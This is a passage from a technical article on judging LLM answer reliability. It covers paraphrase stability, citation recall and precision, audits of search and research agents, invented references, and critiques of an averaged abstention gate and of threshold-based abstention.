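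Even an imperfect filter for meaning lowers the risk a good deal. If 10% of paraphrases are bad and the filter removes 80% of those while keeping all the good ones, about 2% of the remainder are bad. The chance that a set of four includes at least one bad paraphrase then falls from 34% to about 8%. In practice, a strict filter will also discard some good paraphrases, probably the most unusual ones, which are the best test of stability.

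### Facts that the model knows in some wordings only

The opposite problem is a false alarm on a right answer. Feng and colleagues examined questions that all five agents eventually answered correctly, which they took as a sign that the model knew the fact. In the first round, before any exchange, 19% of the agents' answers to these questions were wrong. The share ranged from 11% for popular subjects to 33% for Llama on TruthfulQA.

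Rewording alone would probably cause fewer errors than this, since some of the agents started from a different question about the same fact. Eventual agreement also doesn't fully prove that the agents knew the answer, because some may have yielded to a lucky guess. Still, Feng and colleagues examined 45 of the failures and linked 42% to a large change in wording. In another 22%, a wrong answer was better known in that context than the right one, and in 20% the added context pointed to a different answer.

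A right answer can get a mediocre stability score if the user happened to choose a wording that works when others don't. It therefore makes sense to check an answer with such a score rather than discard it. The answers to the other wordings are also worth reading, since one of them may be right when the original is wrong.

Xin and colleagues reported in October 2026 how rewording a question affects a model's choice among six options. They used conformal prediction, which returns a set of options instead of one answer. The method sets its threshold on questions with known answers, so that the set contains the right option in, say, 90% of cases. With Qwen3-8B's own probabilities, the sets for a question and its rewording differed by 0.36 options on average. Averaging those probabilities over six paraphrases made the sets less stable, increasing the difference to 0.58.

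Xin and colleagues address this with a small classifier that predicts the answer from the model's hidden states. The classifier reduced the difference to 0.20, and averaging its predictions over six paraphrases reduced it to 0.17. The sets also shrank from 2.9 options to 1.4, mostly because of the classifier, with averaging contributing very little. The main method isn't a black-box signal, because it reads hidden states and needs labelled questions for training, but they also describe an extension for models available only through an API.

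Even with the classifier, the share of sets containing the right option fell by 4.5 percentage points on MMLU and 2.7 on a dialogue task when Xin and colleagues set the threshold on original questions and then reworded the test questions. It fell by about one point or less on two other tasks and rose by 2.9 points on a summary task. Because the test uses the same right option after rewording, these changes combine the model's sensitivity to wording with the effect of any paraphrases that changed the question. Separating the two causes would require reading the reworded questions.

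## Citation coverage: checking an answer against its sources

Citation coverage compares an answer with an outside text, so it can expose an error that a model repeats under every wording. If a model dates the theatre's opening to 1913 in every sample but the town history it cites gives 1911, a single comparison reveals the conflict. The check requires documents but no repeated sampling.

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) calls a claim with such support verifiable. A verifiable claim may still be false, but readers can open the source and decide whether to believe it.

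### From an answer to a score

To compute citation coverage, a program splits the answer into claims, finds the cited or supplied passage for each, checks whether the passage supports the claim, and combines the results into a score.

The simplest unit to check is the sentence. Liu, Zhang and Liang used it, and so did *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023), which introduced an automatic test called ALCE. Suppose a sentence says that the theatre opened in 1911 and has 420 seats, but the source confirms only the date. The whole sentence fails, but if the program splits it into two claims, one of them passes. Splitting also requires some rewriting, because a checker can't judge "It reopened in 1955" without knowing what "it" is. The program should leave out sentences that make no claim about the world, such as "Would you like to learn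 more?"

It is often unclear how much text a citation is meant to cover. If a paragraph has three sentences and a single citation at the end, Liu, Zhang and Liang assign it to the last sentence only, so at most one of the three can pass. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, assign it to all three. This works better when one reference is meant to support the whole paragraph, but if the citation was meant only for the last sentence, the other two will appear to be miscited.

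A program can also compare each claim with every document the model received, including those the answer doesn't cite. This shows whether any of the documents support the claim, while checking only the cited passage shows whether readers who follow the citation will find that support.

### Four levels of strictness

Researchers define "support" in several ways, and a published figure is hard to interpret without knowing which definition they used. The table lists the definitions from loosest to strictest.

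| Standard | What passes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A citation is present | Any claim with a link or reference | The page may not exist or may concern something else |
| Words overlap | A claim whose words appear in the source | The source may contradict the claim |
| The passage entails the claim | A claim that must be true if the passage is | The automatic checker may misread either text |
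| A person confirms it | A claim that a reader finds in the source | Readers are slow and sometimes disagree |

Word overlap fails when a source negates the claim. Take the claim "The drug reduced mortality" and a source that reads "The drug did not reduce mortality". If a program treats "reduced" and "reduce" as the same word, it will find all four words of the claim in the source. A source that reads "Treatment lowered the death rate" supports the claim but shares only the word "the" with it. A program that ranks sources by overlap would place the contradicting source above the supporting one.

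An entailment classifier should reject the first source and accept the second. It can make mistakes, so researchers compare its outputs with human judgments.

Human judgments are imperfect too. When Liu, Zhang and Liang had three annotators judge the same answers, pairs of annotators agreed just over 82% of the time on the hardest type of judgment. Assessing an answer with citations took about four minutes, longer than users are likely to spend, especially when there are many sources. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of four search assistants, ChatGPT cited an average of 14.7 sources per response and the other three cited seven or eight.

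### Citation recall and citation precision

Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their statement. Suppose a model makes five claims about the theatre:

| Claim | Citations | Do they fully support it? | Citations that support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1911. | Town history, local newspaper | Yes | 2 of 2 |
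| It has 420 seats. | Theatre's website | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| Ada Brandt designed it. | Heritage register, travel blog | Yes, but the blog doesn't name the architect | 1 of 2 |
| The fire of 1952 hurt nobody. | Newspaper report | No, it mentions two injuries | 0 of 1 |
| It is the oldest theatre in the county. | None | No | – |

Four of the five claims have a citation, so counting citations alone would give 80%. The sources fully support three claims, which gives a recall of 60%. Four of the six citations support their claim, so the precision is 67%.

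An answer with one well-sourced sentence and nine sentences without citations has a precision of 100% and a recall of 10%. Conversely, Liu, Zhang and Liang point out that an answer citing every page on the internet after each statement would have high recall but low precision. They combine the two measures in their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

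For the theatre, this is 0.63.

Some statements need more than one source. In Liu, Zhang and Liang's example, a sentence credits cycling with improving cardiovascular health and lowering cholesterol, and cites one page for each benefit. Neither page supports the whole sentence, but together they do. Both citations therefore count towards precision:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{T_{\text{full}} + T_{\text{partial}}}{N}$$

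$N$ is the number of citations, and $T_{\text{full}}$ is the number that fully support their statement. $T_{\text{partial}}$ is the number that support part of their statement, counted only when no single citation fully supports the statement but its citations together do.

Gao, Yen and colleagues automate both measures with an entailment classifier $\phi$, which returns 1 if a text entails a statement and 0 otherwise. A statement $s$ with a set of cited passages $C$ has a recall of 1 if the classifier finds that the passages, joined into one text, entail it. A statement without citations has a recall of 0. For a citation $c$ to count towards precision, its statement must have a recall of 1 and the citation must not be irrelevant. It is irrelevant if

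$$\phi(c, s) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(C \setminus \{c\}, s) = 1$$

A cited passage is irrelevant if it doesn't support the statement on its own and the other cited passages support the statement without it. The travel blog in the theatre example is therefore irrelevant. Both cycling pages are relevant, because removing either one leaves part of the sentence unsupported.

The rule can be too strict. If the cycling sentence cited two pages about cholesterol and one about cardiovascular health, it would still be supported after the program removed either cholesterol page. The program would therefore mark both as irrelevant and report a precision of one third, whereas Liu, Zhang and Liang's definition gives 100%.

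### Search engines in 2023

Liu, Zhang and Liang used human annotators for the first large test of these measures on commercial products. In February and March 2023, they collected answers from four generative search engines. The 1,450 queries included real Google searches, questions from Reddit and essay questions from an Oxford college's entrance exam. On average, the citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

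| Engine | Citation recall | Citation precision | Usefulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

The engine with the least accurate citations got the highest ratings for usefulness. The correlation between citation precision and usefulness was −0.96, though this is based on averages for only four engines. Liu, Zhang and Liang think copying explains this negative correlation, because a sentence copied from a page is nearly always supported by that page but may not answer the question. When they asked whether cooperation or competition guides the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution.

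### Audits from 2025 and 2026

Later products cite more sources, but many of their claims still lack support. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 800 common medical questions. Depending on the model, the cited sources did not fully support 50% to 90% of the responses, and they contradicted some of them. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half of all responses were not fully supported.

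Those two figures suggest that the unsupported statements were concentrated in certain responses. If each statement independently had a 30% chance of lacking support, a response with five statements would be fully supported only 17% of the time. The average for statements is therefore a poor guide to any one response.

In June and July 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged more than 3,000 answers from AI assistants to questions about the news, in a project by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU). According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a third of the answers had serious sourcing problems and a fifth had major accuracy problems, such as invented or outdated information.

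Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers that appear above its search results, became more accurate while their sourcing got worse. The start-up Oumi tested them on 4,326 searches for the *New York Times*, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. The share of correct answers rose from 85% with Gemini 2 to 91% with Gemini 3. However, the share of those correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. As shares of all answers, the results are:

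| | Gemini 2, October 2025 | Gemini 3, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and fully supported | 54% | 40% |
| Correct but not fully supported | 31% | 51% |
| Wrong | 15% | 9% |

Google's answers improved between the two tests, but a detector that treated every answer without full support as false would have become much less useful. Search Engine Land reports that the questions came from SimpleQA, a benchmark of factual questions, so they may not represent ordinary searches. Oumi used GPT-5 to judge correctness and its own model to judge support. It checked the accuracy of both models by hand and adjusted the totals to account for it. Google told reporters that the study had "serious holes".

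### Research agents

A research agent is a system that searches the web repeatedly and writes a long report. Onweller and colleagues tested agents based on 14 models by checking whether each cited link opened, whether the page was on the same topic as the claim, and whether it supported the facts in the claim. A language model made the last two judgments. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
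|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

Links in GPT-5.4's reports mostly led to working pages on the right topics, but fewer than half of those pages supported the claim they were cited for. Newer models were not reliably better, since GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored below Opus 4.5. These percentages are closer to citation precision than to recall because they exclude claims without citations.

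The test set contained 130 questions, but the share of questions for which each model produced a valid report is always a multiple of one thirtieth. That suggests each model answered about 30 questions, so small differences between models mean little. Assigning a citation to all the uncited sentences before it may also have lowered the scores.

Onweller and colleagues then limited how many times an agent could call its tools, such as search. With at most two calls, the linked pages supported 79% of GPT-5.4's cited claims and 80% of Claude Opus 4.6's. With up to 150 calls, the figures were 17% and 58%, though the links still worked and the pages were still relevant. They conclude that too much information makes models confuse their sources. The drop could also occur because longer research produces more specific claims, which are harder to support. Their test doesn't separate the two explanations.

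In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) distinguish between claims that have no support and claims that cite the wrong source. They build two tables with a row for each statement and a column for each source. A cell in the citation table $C$ is 1 if the statement cites the source, and the same cell in the support table $S$ is 1 if the source supports the statement. Two measures follow:

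$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\sum C_{ij}S_{ij}}{\sum C_{ij}}, \qquad \text{thoroughness} = \frac{\sum C_{ij}S_{ij}}{\sum S_{ij}}$$

Accuracy is the share of citations that point to a supporting source, much like citation precision. Thoroughness is the share of cases where a source supports a statement in which the answer cites that source for that statement. In the paper's example, four of the seven citations are accurate, so accuracy is 57%. There are ten cases where a source supports a statement, and the answer cites the source in four of them, so thoroughness is 40%. A separate measure gives the share of relevant statements that no listed source supports.

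Researchers tested citation support in public products in August 2025, using 303 questions. In GPT-5's research mode, 12.5% of relevant statements had no support from any listed source. The figure was 54% for Gemini's research mode, 75% for YouChat's, 90% for Copilot's and 97.5% for Perplexity's.

The highest figures look doubtful. Perplexity's reports averaged about 30 statements and six citations, and 58% of the citations were accurate. That makes three or four accurate citations per report, yet only 2.5% of the relevant statements, which averaged about seven per report, had any support. Both figures can be right only if nearly all the accurate citations belonged to statements that the judge considered irrelevant to the question. The program also left out about 15% of the linked pages because it couldn't read them, so it may have missed support for some statements.

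### References that don't exist

Invented references are the easiest citation errors to detect, because a program can look for the source without judging what it means. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested more than 53,000 web addresses cited by ten models and agents. Between 5% and 18% did not open, depending on the system. They classed a dead address as invented if the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine had no copy of the page from any date, which was true of 3% to 13% of all addresses. The archive doesn't save every page, so some of these addresses may have been real.

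Rao and colleagues report that research agents invented 10.7% of their web addresses, compared with 4.8% for models with ordinary web search. That gap comes almost entirely from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agent, which supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' addresses and invented 13.3% of its own. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, below the average for ordinary search.

In a second test, three models could check addresses with a tool before giving their final answers. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of addresses, often because a site blocked automated visits, but most of those pages opened in a real browser. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing addresses that the tool had already rejected.

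Some recent systems for academic research invent few or no references. *BizSage* (2026) presents a system that produced 894 citations without inventing any, although its developers ran the test themselves. Two rival systems invented only five and two references. But about 40% of the real works that one of these rivals cited came from unrelated fields, a fault that checking whether references exist can't detect.

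### How often automatic checkers are wrong

Most of these audits use a program to judge whether the sources support the answer, so the program's errors affect the results. Researchers have compared several of these programs with human judges.

| Checker | Comparison with people |
|---|---|
| ALCE, citation recall | Same verdict in 85.1% of cases |
| ALCE, citation precision | Same verdict in 77.6% of cases |
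| Wu and colleagues' medical checker, in an earlier version of the study | 88% agreement with a consensus of three physicians |
| DeepTRACE | Correlation of 0.62 on 100 judgments |

The medical figure comes from *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024). The DeepTRACE correlation would correspond to about 81% agreement if the people and the program each found support in half the cases. Onweller and colleagues cite a similar result from AttributionBench, a test for support checkers, where a GPT-3.5 model fine-tuned for the task scored about 80% on a measure that weights supported and unsupported claims equally.

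Even a checker with an accuracy of 85% can distort an average. If $s$ is the true share of supported claims, $a$ is the chance that the checker accepts a supported claim, and $b$ is the chance that it rejects an unsupported one, the measured share is

$$m = sa + (1-s)(1-b)$$

With $a$ and $b$ both at 0.85, a true share of 90% appears as 78%, while a true share of 25% appears as 32.5%. Good systems look worse than they are and bad ones look better. Someone who knows both error rates can reverse the formula:

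$$s = \frac{m + b - 1}{a + b - 1}$$

A measured share of 60% would then mean a true share of about 64%. This correction fixes only the average and doesn't show which claims the checker misjudged.

The program's errors sometimes cancel out without any correction. On one of ALCE's datasets, the program measured a citation recall of 75.3% for ChatGPT, and human annotators measured 74.7%. The program can therefore estimate a whole system's citation recall accurately while getting about one verdict in seven wrong.

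The checker agrees less with human annotators when a system uses it to choose answers. Gao, Yen and colleagues sampled four responses to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic citation recall. This raised recall by 8.6 percentage points according to the checker, but by only 4.6 according to the annotators. Some responses were evidently chosen because of the checker's mistakes. On another dataset, the gains were closer, at 10.2 and 8.9 points. A developer who uses one checker to select answers should therefore use a different one, or people, to evaluate them.

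### Sources that are wrong or out of date

Even a perfect checker would accept the wrong ticket price if it came from the museum's old leaflet. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article about health misinformation, separates three questions that readers should ask: whether a source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. Citation coverage deals with the first two. Adequacy depends on factors such as the source's date, the study's design, the people it covered and the institution behind it. For example, a trial in adults may fully support a statement about a safe dose but be a poor guide to the dose for a child.

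Supplying documents can turn a model's correct answer into a wrong one. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues cite ClashEval, a 2024 test in which models replaced correct knowledge with incorrect retrieved content more than 60% of the time. When this happens, the answer becomes false while its citation coverage rises.

The name of a cited website is a weak substitute for checking its content. In Oumi's test, Facebook was the second most common of the 5,380 sources that Google cited, and Reddit was fourth. The Decoder reports that Facebook appeared in 7% of wrong answers and 5% of correct ones, so a rule against citing Facebook would have removed few errors.

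A second source helps only if it is independent of the first. Ten websites may copy the same wrong date from one press release, and a checker that examines each page separately will count them as ten supporting sources. Pages written by language models cause a similar problem, since they may contain the error that the citation is supposed to rule out.

### Sources that disagree

Suppose the town history dates the theatre's opening to 1911 and a newspaper from the time gives 1913. A model gets a perfect score whether it answers 1911 and cites the town history or answers 1913 and cites the newspaper, even though it doesn't mention the disagreement. Citation recall and precision can't detect this omission because they only compare the claim with the passages cited for it.

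To find such conflicts, a program has to check the claim against all the retrieved documents and record contradictions as well as support. In this example, it would find one document for 1911 and one against. It could then lower the score or ask the model to mention both dates. Counting sources isn't a good way to choose between the dates, because the newspaper may be right even if five later books copied the town history.

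Narayanan Venkit and colleagues provide some indirect evidence of how often systems leave out the other side. They asked each product 168 questions about controversial topics, worded to favour one side, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels. They called an answer one-sided unless it contained at least one statement for and one against the position in the question. In research modes, the share of one-sided answers ranged from 55% (GPT-5) to 95% (Copilot). The evidence is indirect because most of these questions are about opinions, and an answer may count as one-sided even if the model found no sources for the other view. Conflicting evidence also causes problems for scores that combine several signals, with a 70% failure rate in a test by Hintsanen (2026).

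### Citations attached afterwards

A model may answer from memory and then look for a page to match, which Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. Readers tend to assume that the answer came from the cited source. The paper calls a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also helped cause the model to make it. If a model answers "Berlin" from memory when asked for Germany's capital, then cites a document that names Berlin as the capital, the citation is correct but unfaithful.

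Wallat and colleagues looked for this behaviour in Command R+, a model trained to answer from supplied documents. They first had it answer questions from Natural Questions with five retrieved passages. They then took a short phrase that the model had cited, usually two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of another document that didn't support the claim. They asked again and checked whether the model cited the altered document for the same phrase. The results cover only the 63% to 70% of cases in which the model repeated the phrase.

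| Document that received the phrase | Share of cases in which the model cited it |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A document the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A document the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The model evidently attached many citations by matching words. Wallat and colleagues write that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful, which goes beyond what they measured. The 57% is the share of altered documents that the model cited, and the phrases planted in those documents made mistaken citations more likely than in ordinary use. They tested only one model, so the rate for other systems could be quite different.

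A citation is weaker evidence if a program searched for support until it found some than if the system selected the document before it wrote the answer. Suppose an answer is false and each of 100 candidate passages has an independent 1% chance of wrongly passing the support check. The chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%. How the citation was found may not matter to a reader who opens the source and finds the claim there.

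In a 2025 study cited by Onweller and colleagues, Saxena and others compared citations that models write along with the answer with citations added later. They found a consistent trade-off between how many claims have a citation and how many of the citations are correct.

### True answers without a source

Gao, Yen and colleagues also compared answers written from retrieved passages with answers written from memory. In the first case, ChatGPT received five retrieved passages and cited them as it wrote. In the second, it received none, and a search program later attached the best match from 100 passages to each statement. The test used three datasets: ASQA (ambiguous factual questions), QAMPARI (questions whose answer is a list) and ELI5 (requests for explanations posted on Reddit). Correctness is the share of the expected answers or claims that the response included, except that five correct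 items were enough for full marks on QAMPARI.

| Dataset | Correctness, with passages | Correctness, from memory | Citation recall, with passages | Citation recall, from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 40.4 | 38.3 | 73.6 | 26.7 |
| QAMPARI | 20.8 | 32.9 | 20.5 | 10.0 |
| ELI5 | 12.0 | 18.6 | 51.1 | 15.5 |

On QAMPARI and ELI5, the answers from memory covered more of the expected content but had much lower citation recall. Gao, Yen and colleagues read the responses and found that coverage was lower with documents because irrelevant passages distracted the model. They also found that citation recall was lower from memory because many correct statements didn't resemble any retrieved passage closely enough for the program to match them. The model was an early version of ChatGPT, and newer models may be less easily distracted.

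If there are no documents, citation recall is zero for every answer, including "Paris is the capital of France", so a system that abstains whenever the score is low would refuse to answer anything. The zero means only that nobody has checked the claim, not that a source contradicts it. Onweller and colleagues' support check gives a 0 in both cases, and also when the judge is uncertain. A more useful program would report separately whether it found support, a contradiction or nothing. It could then search again when it found nothing and warn the user when it found a contradiction.

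## A score that averages the three signals, and how it was tested

A user learns more from separate reports of support, contradiction and missing evidence than from a single number, but a single number makes it simple for an automatic system to decide whether to show an answer. *Hallucination as Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) averages sampling agreement, paraphrase stability and citation coverage into one score, and the system abstains when the score is too poor.

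The title describes hallucination as a sorting error, in which the model presents text from its own memory as if evidence supported it. Hintsanen therefore measures unsupported output, so an answer can count as a hallucination even if it is true.

### Computing the score

The program receives a question and a context, which is a text that may or may not contain the evidence needed to answer. Suppose the question is when the theatre opened and the context is a page of town history. The program computes three values between 0 and 1:

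| Signal | How the program measures it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $A$, sampling agreement | Vote share of the most common of three sampled answers | 2 of 3, or 0.67 |
| $P$, paraphrase stability | Word overlap between answers after the question is reworded | 0.50 |
| $C$, citation coverage | Share of the answer's content words that appear in the context | 4 of 5, or 0.80 |

Content words are those that carry meaning, unlike "the" or "of". The support deficit is one minus the average of the three values:

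$$S = 1 - \frac{A + P + C}{3}$$

In the example, $S$ is 0.34. The system abstains if $S$ is above 0.55, so it would answer here. Hintsanen calls this rule a structural gate.

The measures of $P$ and $C$ are crude because both compare words without regard to meaning. An entailment check would be a stronger version of $C$.

### What the average lets through

The system answers whenever

$$A + P + C \ge 3 \times (1 - 0.55) = 1.35$$

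No signal can block an answer by itself, because if the other two are perfect, the sum is already 2 and the third makes no difference. With three samples, $A$ can only be 0.33, 0.67 or 1, so the whole rule fits in a small table. Each cell gives the lowest paraphrase stability at which the system still answers.

| | $C = 0$ | $C = 0.5$ | $C = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three samples agree ($A = 1$) | 0.35 | any value | any value |
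| Two of three agree ($A = 0.67$) | 0.68 | 0.18 | any value |
| All three differ ($A = 0.33$) | never answers | 0.52 | 0.02 |

The left column should worry a user who relies on the gate to stop unsupported answers. Suppose a model has learned that Napoleon was unusually short and gives that answer in the same words every time. With no source, $A$ and $P$ are 1 and $C$ is 0, so $S$ is 0.33 and the answer passes easily. Two of the three signals measure the model's agreement with itself and together carry two thirds of the weight, so an error that the model repeats across samples and paraphrases passes whether or not any source supports it.

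The bottom right cell has the opposite weakness. If the context reads "The theatre opened in 1911 and the cinema in 1913", the wrong answer "The theatre opened in 1913" gets a perfect $C$, because all its words appear in the context. The gate would accept this answer even if all three samples disagreed, as long as the answers to the reworded questions had a few words in common.

A stricter rule would set a minimum for each signal. The next table uses invented values to compare the gate, which requires an average of at least 0.45, with a rule that requires at least 0.45 from every signal.

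| Answer | $A$ | $P$ | $C$ | $S$ | Gate | Each signal at least 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconception, no source | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | answers | abstains |
| Scattered guesses, all words in the context | 0.33 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.52 | answers | abstains |
| Right answer, worded differently each time | 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.33 | answers | abstains |
| One side of a conflict between sources | 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.03 | answers | answers |

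The stricter rule rejects the first two answers but also the third, which is right. It can reject many right answers. If a right answer had an independent 90% chance of passing each minimum, it would pass all three only 73% of the time. Averaging has the advantage that one badly measured signal isn't enough to reject a good answer. But it also means strong agreement can make up for having no evidence at all, which is odd for a score meant to measure support.

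### The test and its results

Hintsanen wrote 50 questions by hand, ten for each of five conditions. In one condition, the context contained the answer. Another supplied sources that contradicted each other, and a third pressured the model to answer when it should have abstained. A justified abstention counted as correct.

The test used three OpenAI models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-turbo. All were already old when the paper came out in March 2026. OpenAI (2026) had announced in January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February but keep it available to developers for the time being.

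Each model ran in four set-ups: with no safeguard, with an instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient, with the gate, and with both. Without a safeguard, the models hallucinated on 30% to 50% of the questions. The table gives the results for the other three set-ups.

| Set-up | Hallucination, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Hallucination, GPT-3.5-turbo | Correct on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
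| Instruction only | 0% | 6% | 90% |
| Gate only | at least 14% | – | 100% |
| Instruction and gate | 0% | 4% | 90% |

The 14% is a minimum because it counts only the conflicting-source questions, where the gate let through seven hallucinations out of ten for each of the two GPT-4o models. Under the instruction, these two models lost one point in ten on answerable questions because they abstained. GPT-3.5-turbo also got one of the ten wrong in the combined set-up, but by giving an unsupported answer.

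The instruction alone reduced hallucinations to zero for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Adding the gate changed neither that figure nor the number of needless abstentions, so the results for these two models don't support the paper's conclusion that near-zero hallucination required both mechanisms. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the combined system had two hallucinations in 50 questions instead of three.

### Why conflicting sources defeat the gate

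If the town history gives 1911 and a newspaper gives 1913, a model that answers 1913 in every sample and for every paraphrase can score close to 1 on all three signals, because its answers agree and one of the sources contains 1913.

An answer could pass the gate with lower values than those. On the conflicting-source questions, the lowest values Hintsanen reports are 0.67 for $A$, 0.46 for $P$ and 0.26 for $C$. An answer with all three would have a sum of 1.39 and a support deficit of 0.54, just low enough to pass. A slightly lower threshold would catch that answer but not one with perfect agreement and full word overlap, so a better threshold can't solve the problem.

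The instruction did much better on these questions because a model that reads both sources can detect that they disagree. Hintsanen proposes adding a fourth signal that checks the context for contradictions, regardless of the model's answer. It could come from an entailment classifier or from separately prompting the model to list disagreements. The fourth signal would need to be able to block an answer by itself, because in an average three high values could outweigh it, just as two high values now outweigh a missing source.

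### How much ten questions can show

With ten questions per condition, each question is worth ten percentage points. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual formula for error bars makes them too narrow in small tests, because it relies on the central limit theorem, which describes how averages behave in large samples. If a model gets ten out of ten, the formula gives an error bar of zero width, as if the result were certain.

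In simulations with known true accuracies, Bowyer and colleagues found that two alternatives were much more reliable. One is a Bayesian interval and the other is the Wilson interval, which for a share $\hat p$ of $n$ questions is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. Applied to the results above, it gives:

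| Result | Count | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gate only, hallucinations on conflicting sources (each GPT-4o model) | 7 of 10 | 40–89% |
| Gate only, correct on answerable questions | 10 of 10 | 72–100% |
| Instruction only, correct on answerable questions | 9 of 10 | 60–98% |
| Instruction only, hallucinations by GPT-3.5-turbo | 3 of 50 | 2–16% |
| Both, hallucinations by GPT-3.5-turbo | 2 of 50 | 1–13% |

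These intervals are calculated as if the questions were a random sample from a larger set. But one person wrote the questions to illustrate particular failures, so results on users' actual questions could differ by more than the intervals indicate.

Some findings are solid despite the small samples. With or without the gate, the instruction cut hallucinations in both GPT-4o models from at least 15 of 50 questions to none, an effect too large to be luck. The gate's weakness on conflicting sources doesn't depend on the exact 70%, because it follows from the formula.

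The evidence comparing the safeguards is much weaker. Hintsanen counts the gate's 100% on answerable questions, against 90% for the instruction, as support for the hypothesis that the gate does better in at least one condition. The same gap appeared for all three models, but they answered the same ten questions, so one badly worded question could explain all three results. If the combined system differed from the instruction on only one of GPT-3.5-turbo's 50 questions, chance alone would favour the combined system half the time.

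### The test without documents

A second test used 100 questions from TruthfulQA with an empty context, so the right response was always to abstain. The gate abstained on 98% to 100% of the questions with every model it was applied to, while GPT-3.5-turbo with only the instruction abstained on 62%. Hintsanen concludes that the gate guarantees a minimum level of abstention regardless of how capable the model is.

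With no context, $C$ is zero for every answer, and the rule becomes

$$A + P \ge 1.35$$

A model that gives the same answer in the same words will pass this gate. Models often repeat the misconceptions that TruthfulQA targets, and semantic entropy did barely better than chance on these questions in tests by Feng and colleagues. A gate that measured agreement in meaning would therefore probably let many of these misconceptions through.

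It let through almost none, most likely because the wording of the answers varied. For example, "No, Napoleon was of average height" and "He was about as tall as most Frenchmen of his time" agree completely but share only the words "was" and "of". If full-sentence answers vary like this, $P$ is low, and $A$ is also low if the program counts differently worded answers as different. The high abstention rate may then reflect the missing documents and the varied wording more than any uncertainty in the model. Publishing $A$ and $P$ for each question, along with a human judgment of whether the answers agreed in meaning, would settle whether this inference from the formula is correct.

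The test also can't show whether the gate can distinguish good answers from bad ones, because answering never earns credit. A program that abstained whenever the context was empty would score 100% without calling a model. For a service that must answer only from supplied documents, this rule would need less computation than the gate and be stricter. Hintsanen says that the test measures only whether the system withholds answers and isn't a score on TruthfulQA.

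### An instruction compared with an outside threshold

An instruction lets the model decide whether to answer, while an external gate decides by applying a fixed threshold to a score. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) compares the two approaches on a larger scale, though without supplied documents. The main test covered 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt stated a scoring rule with a threshold $t$: a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention $t$. To maximize its expected score, a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above $t$.

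The prompt's wording affected how often the models abstained far more than the threshold did. At $t = 0.75$, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", the figure rose to 91%. With that line, raising $t$ from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, and in the wrong direction.

For the outside threshold, Moon asked each model in a new conversation whether its answer was correct and read the probability it gave to "yes". Moon then used labelled questions to convert this probability into an estimate of the chance that the answer was right, and the program showed the answer only if that estimate was above $t$. This isn't a black-box signal, because it needs token probabilities. The table gives averages for 500 questions.

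| Threshold $t$ | Answer rate, "I abstain" line | Accuracy of answers | Answer rate, outside threshold | Accuracy of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

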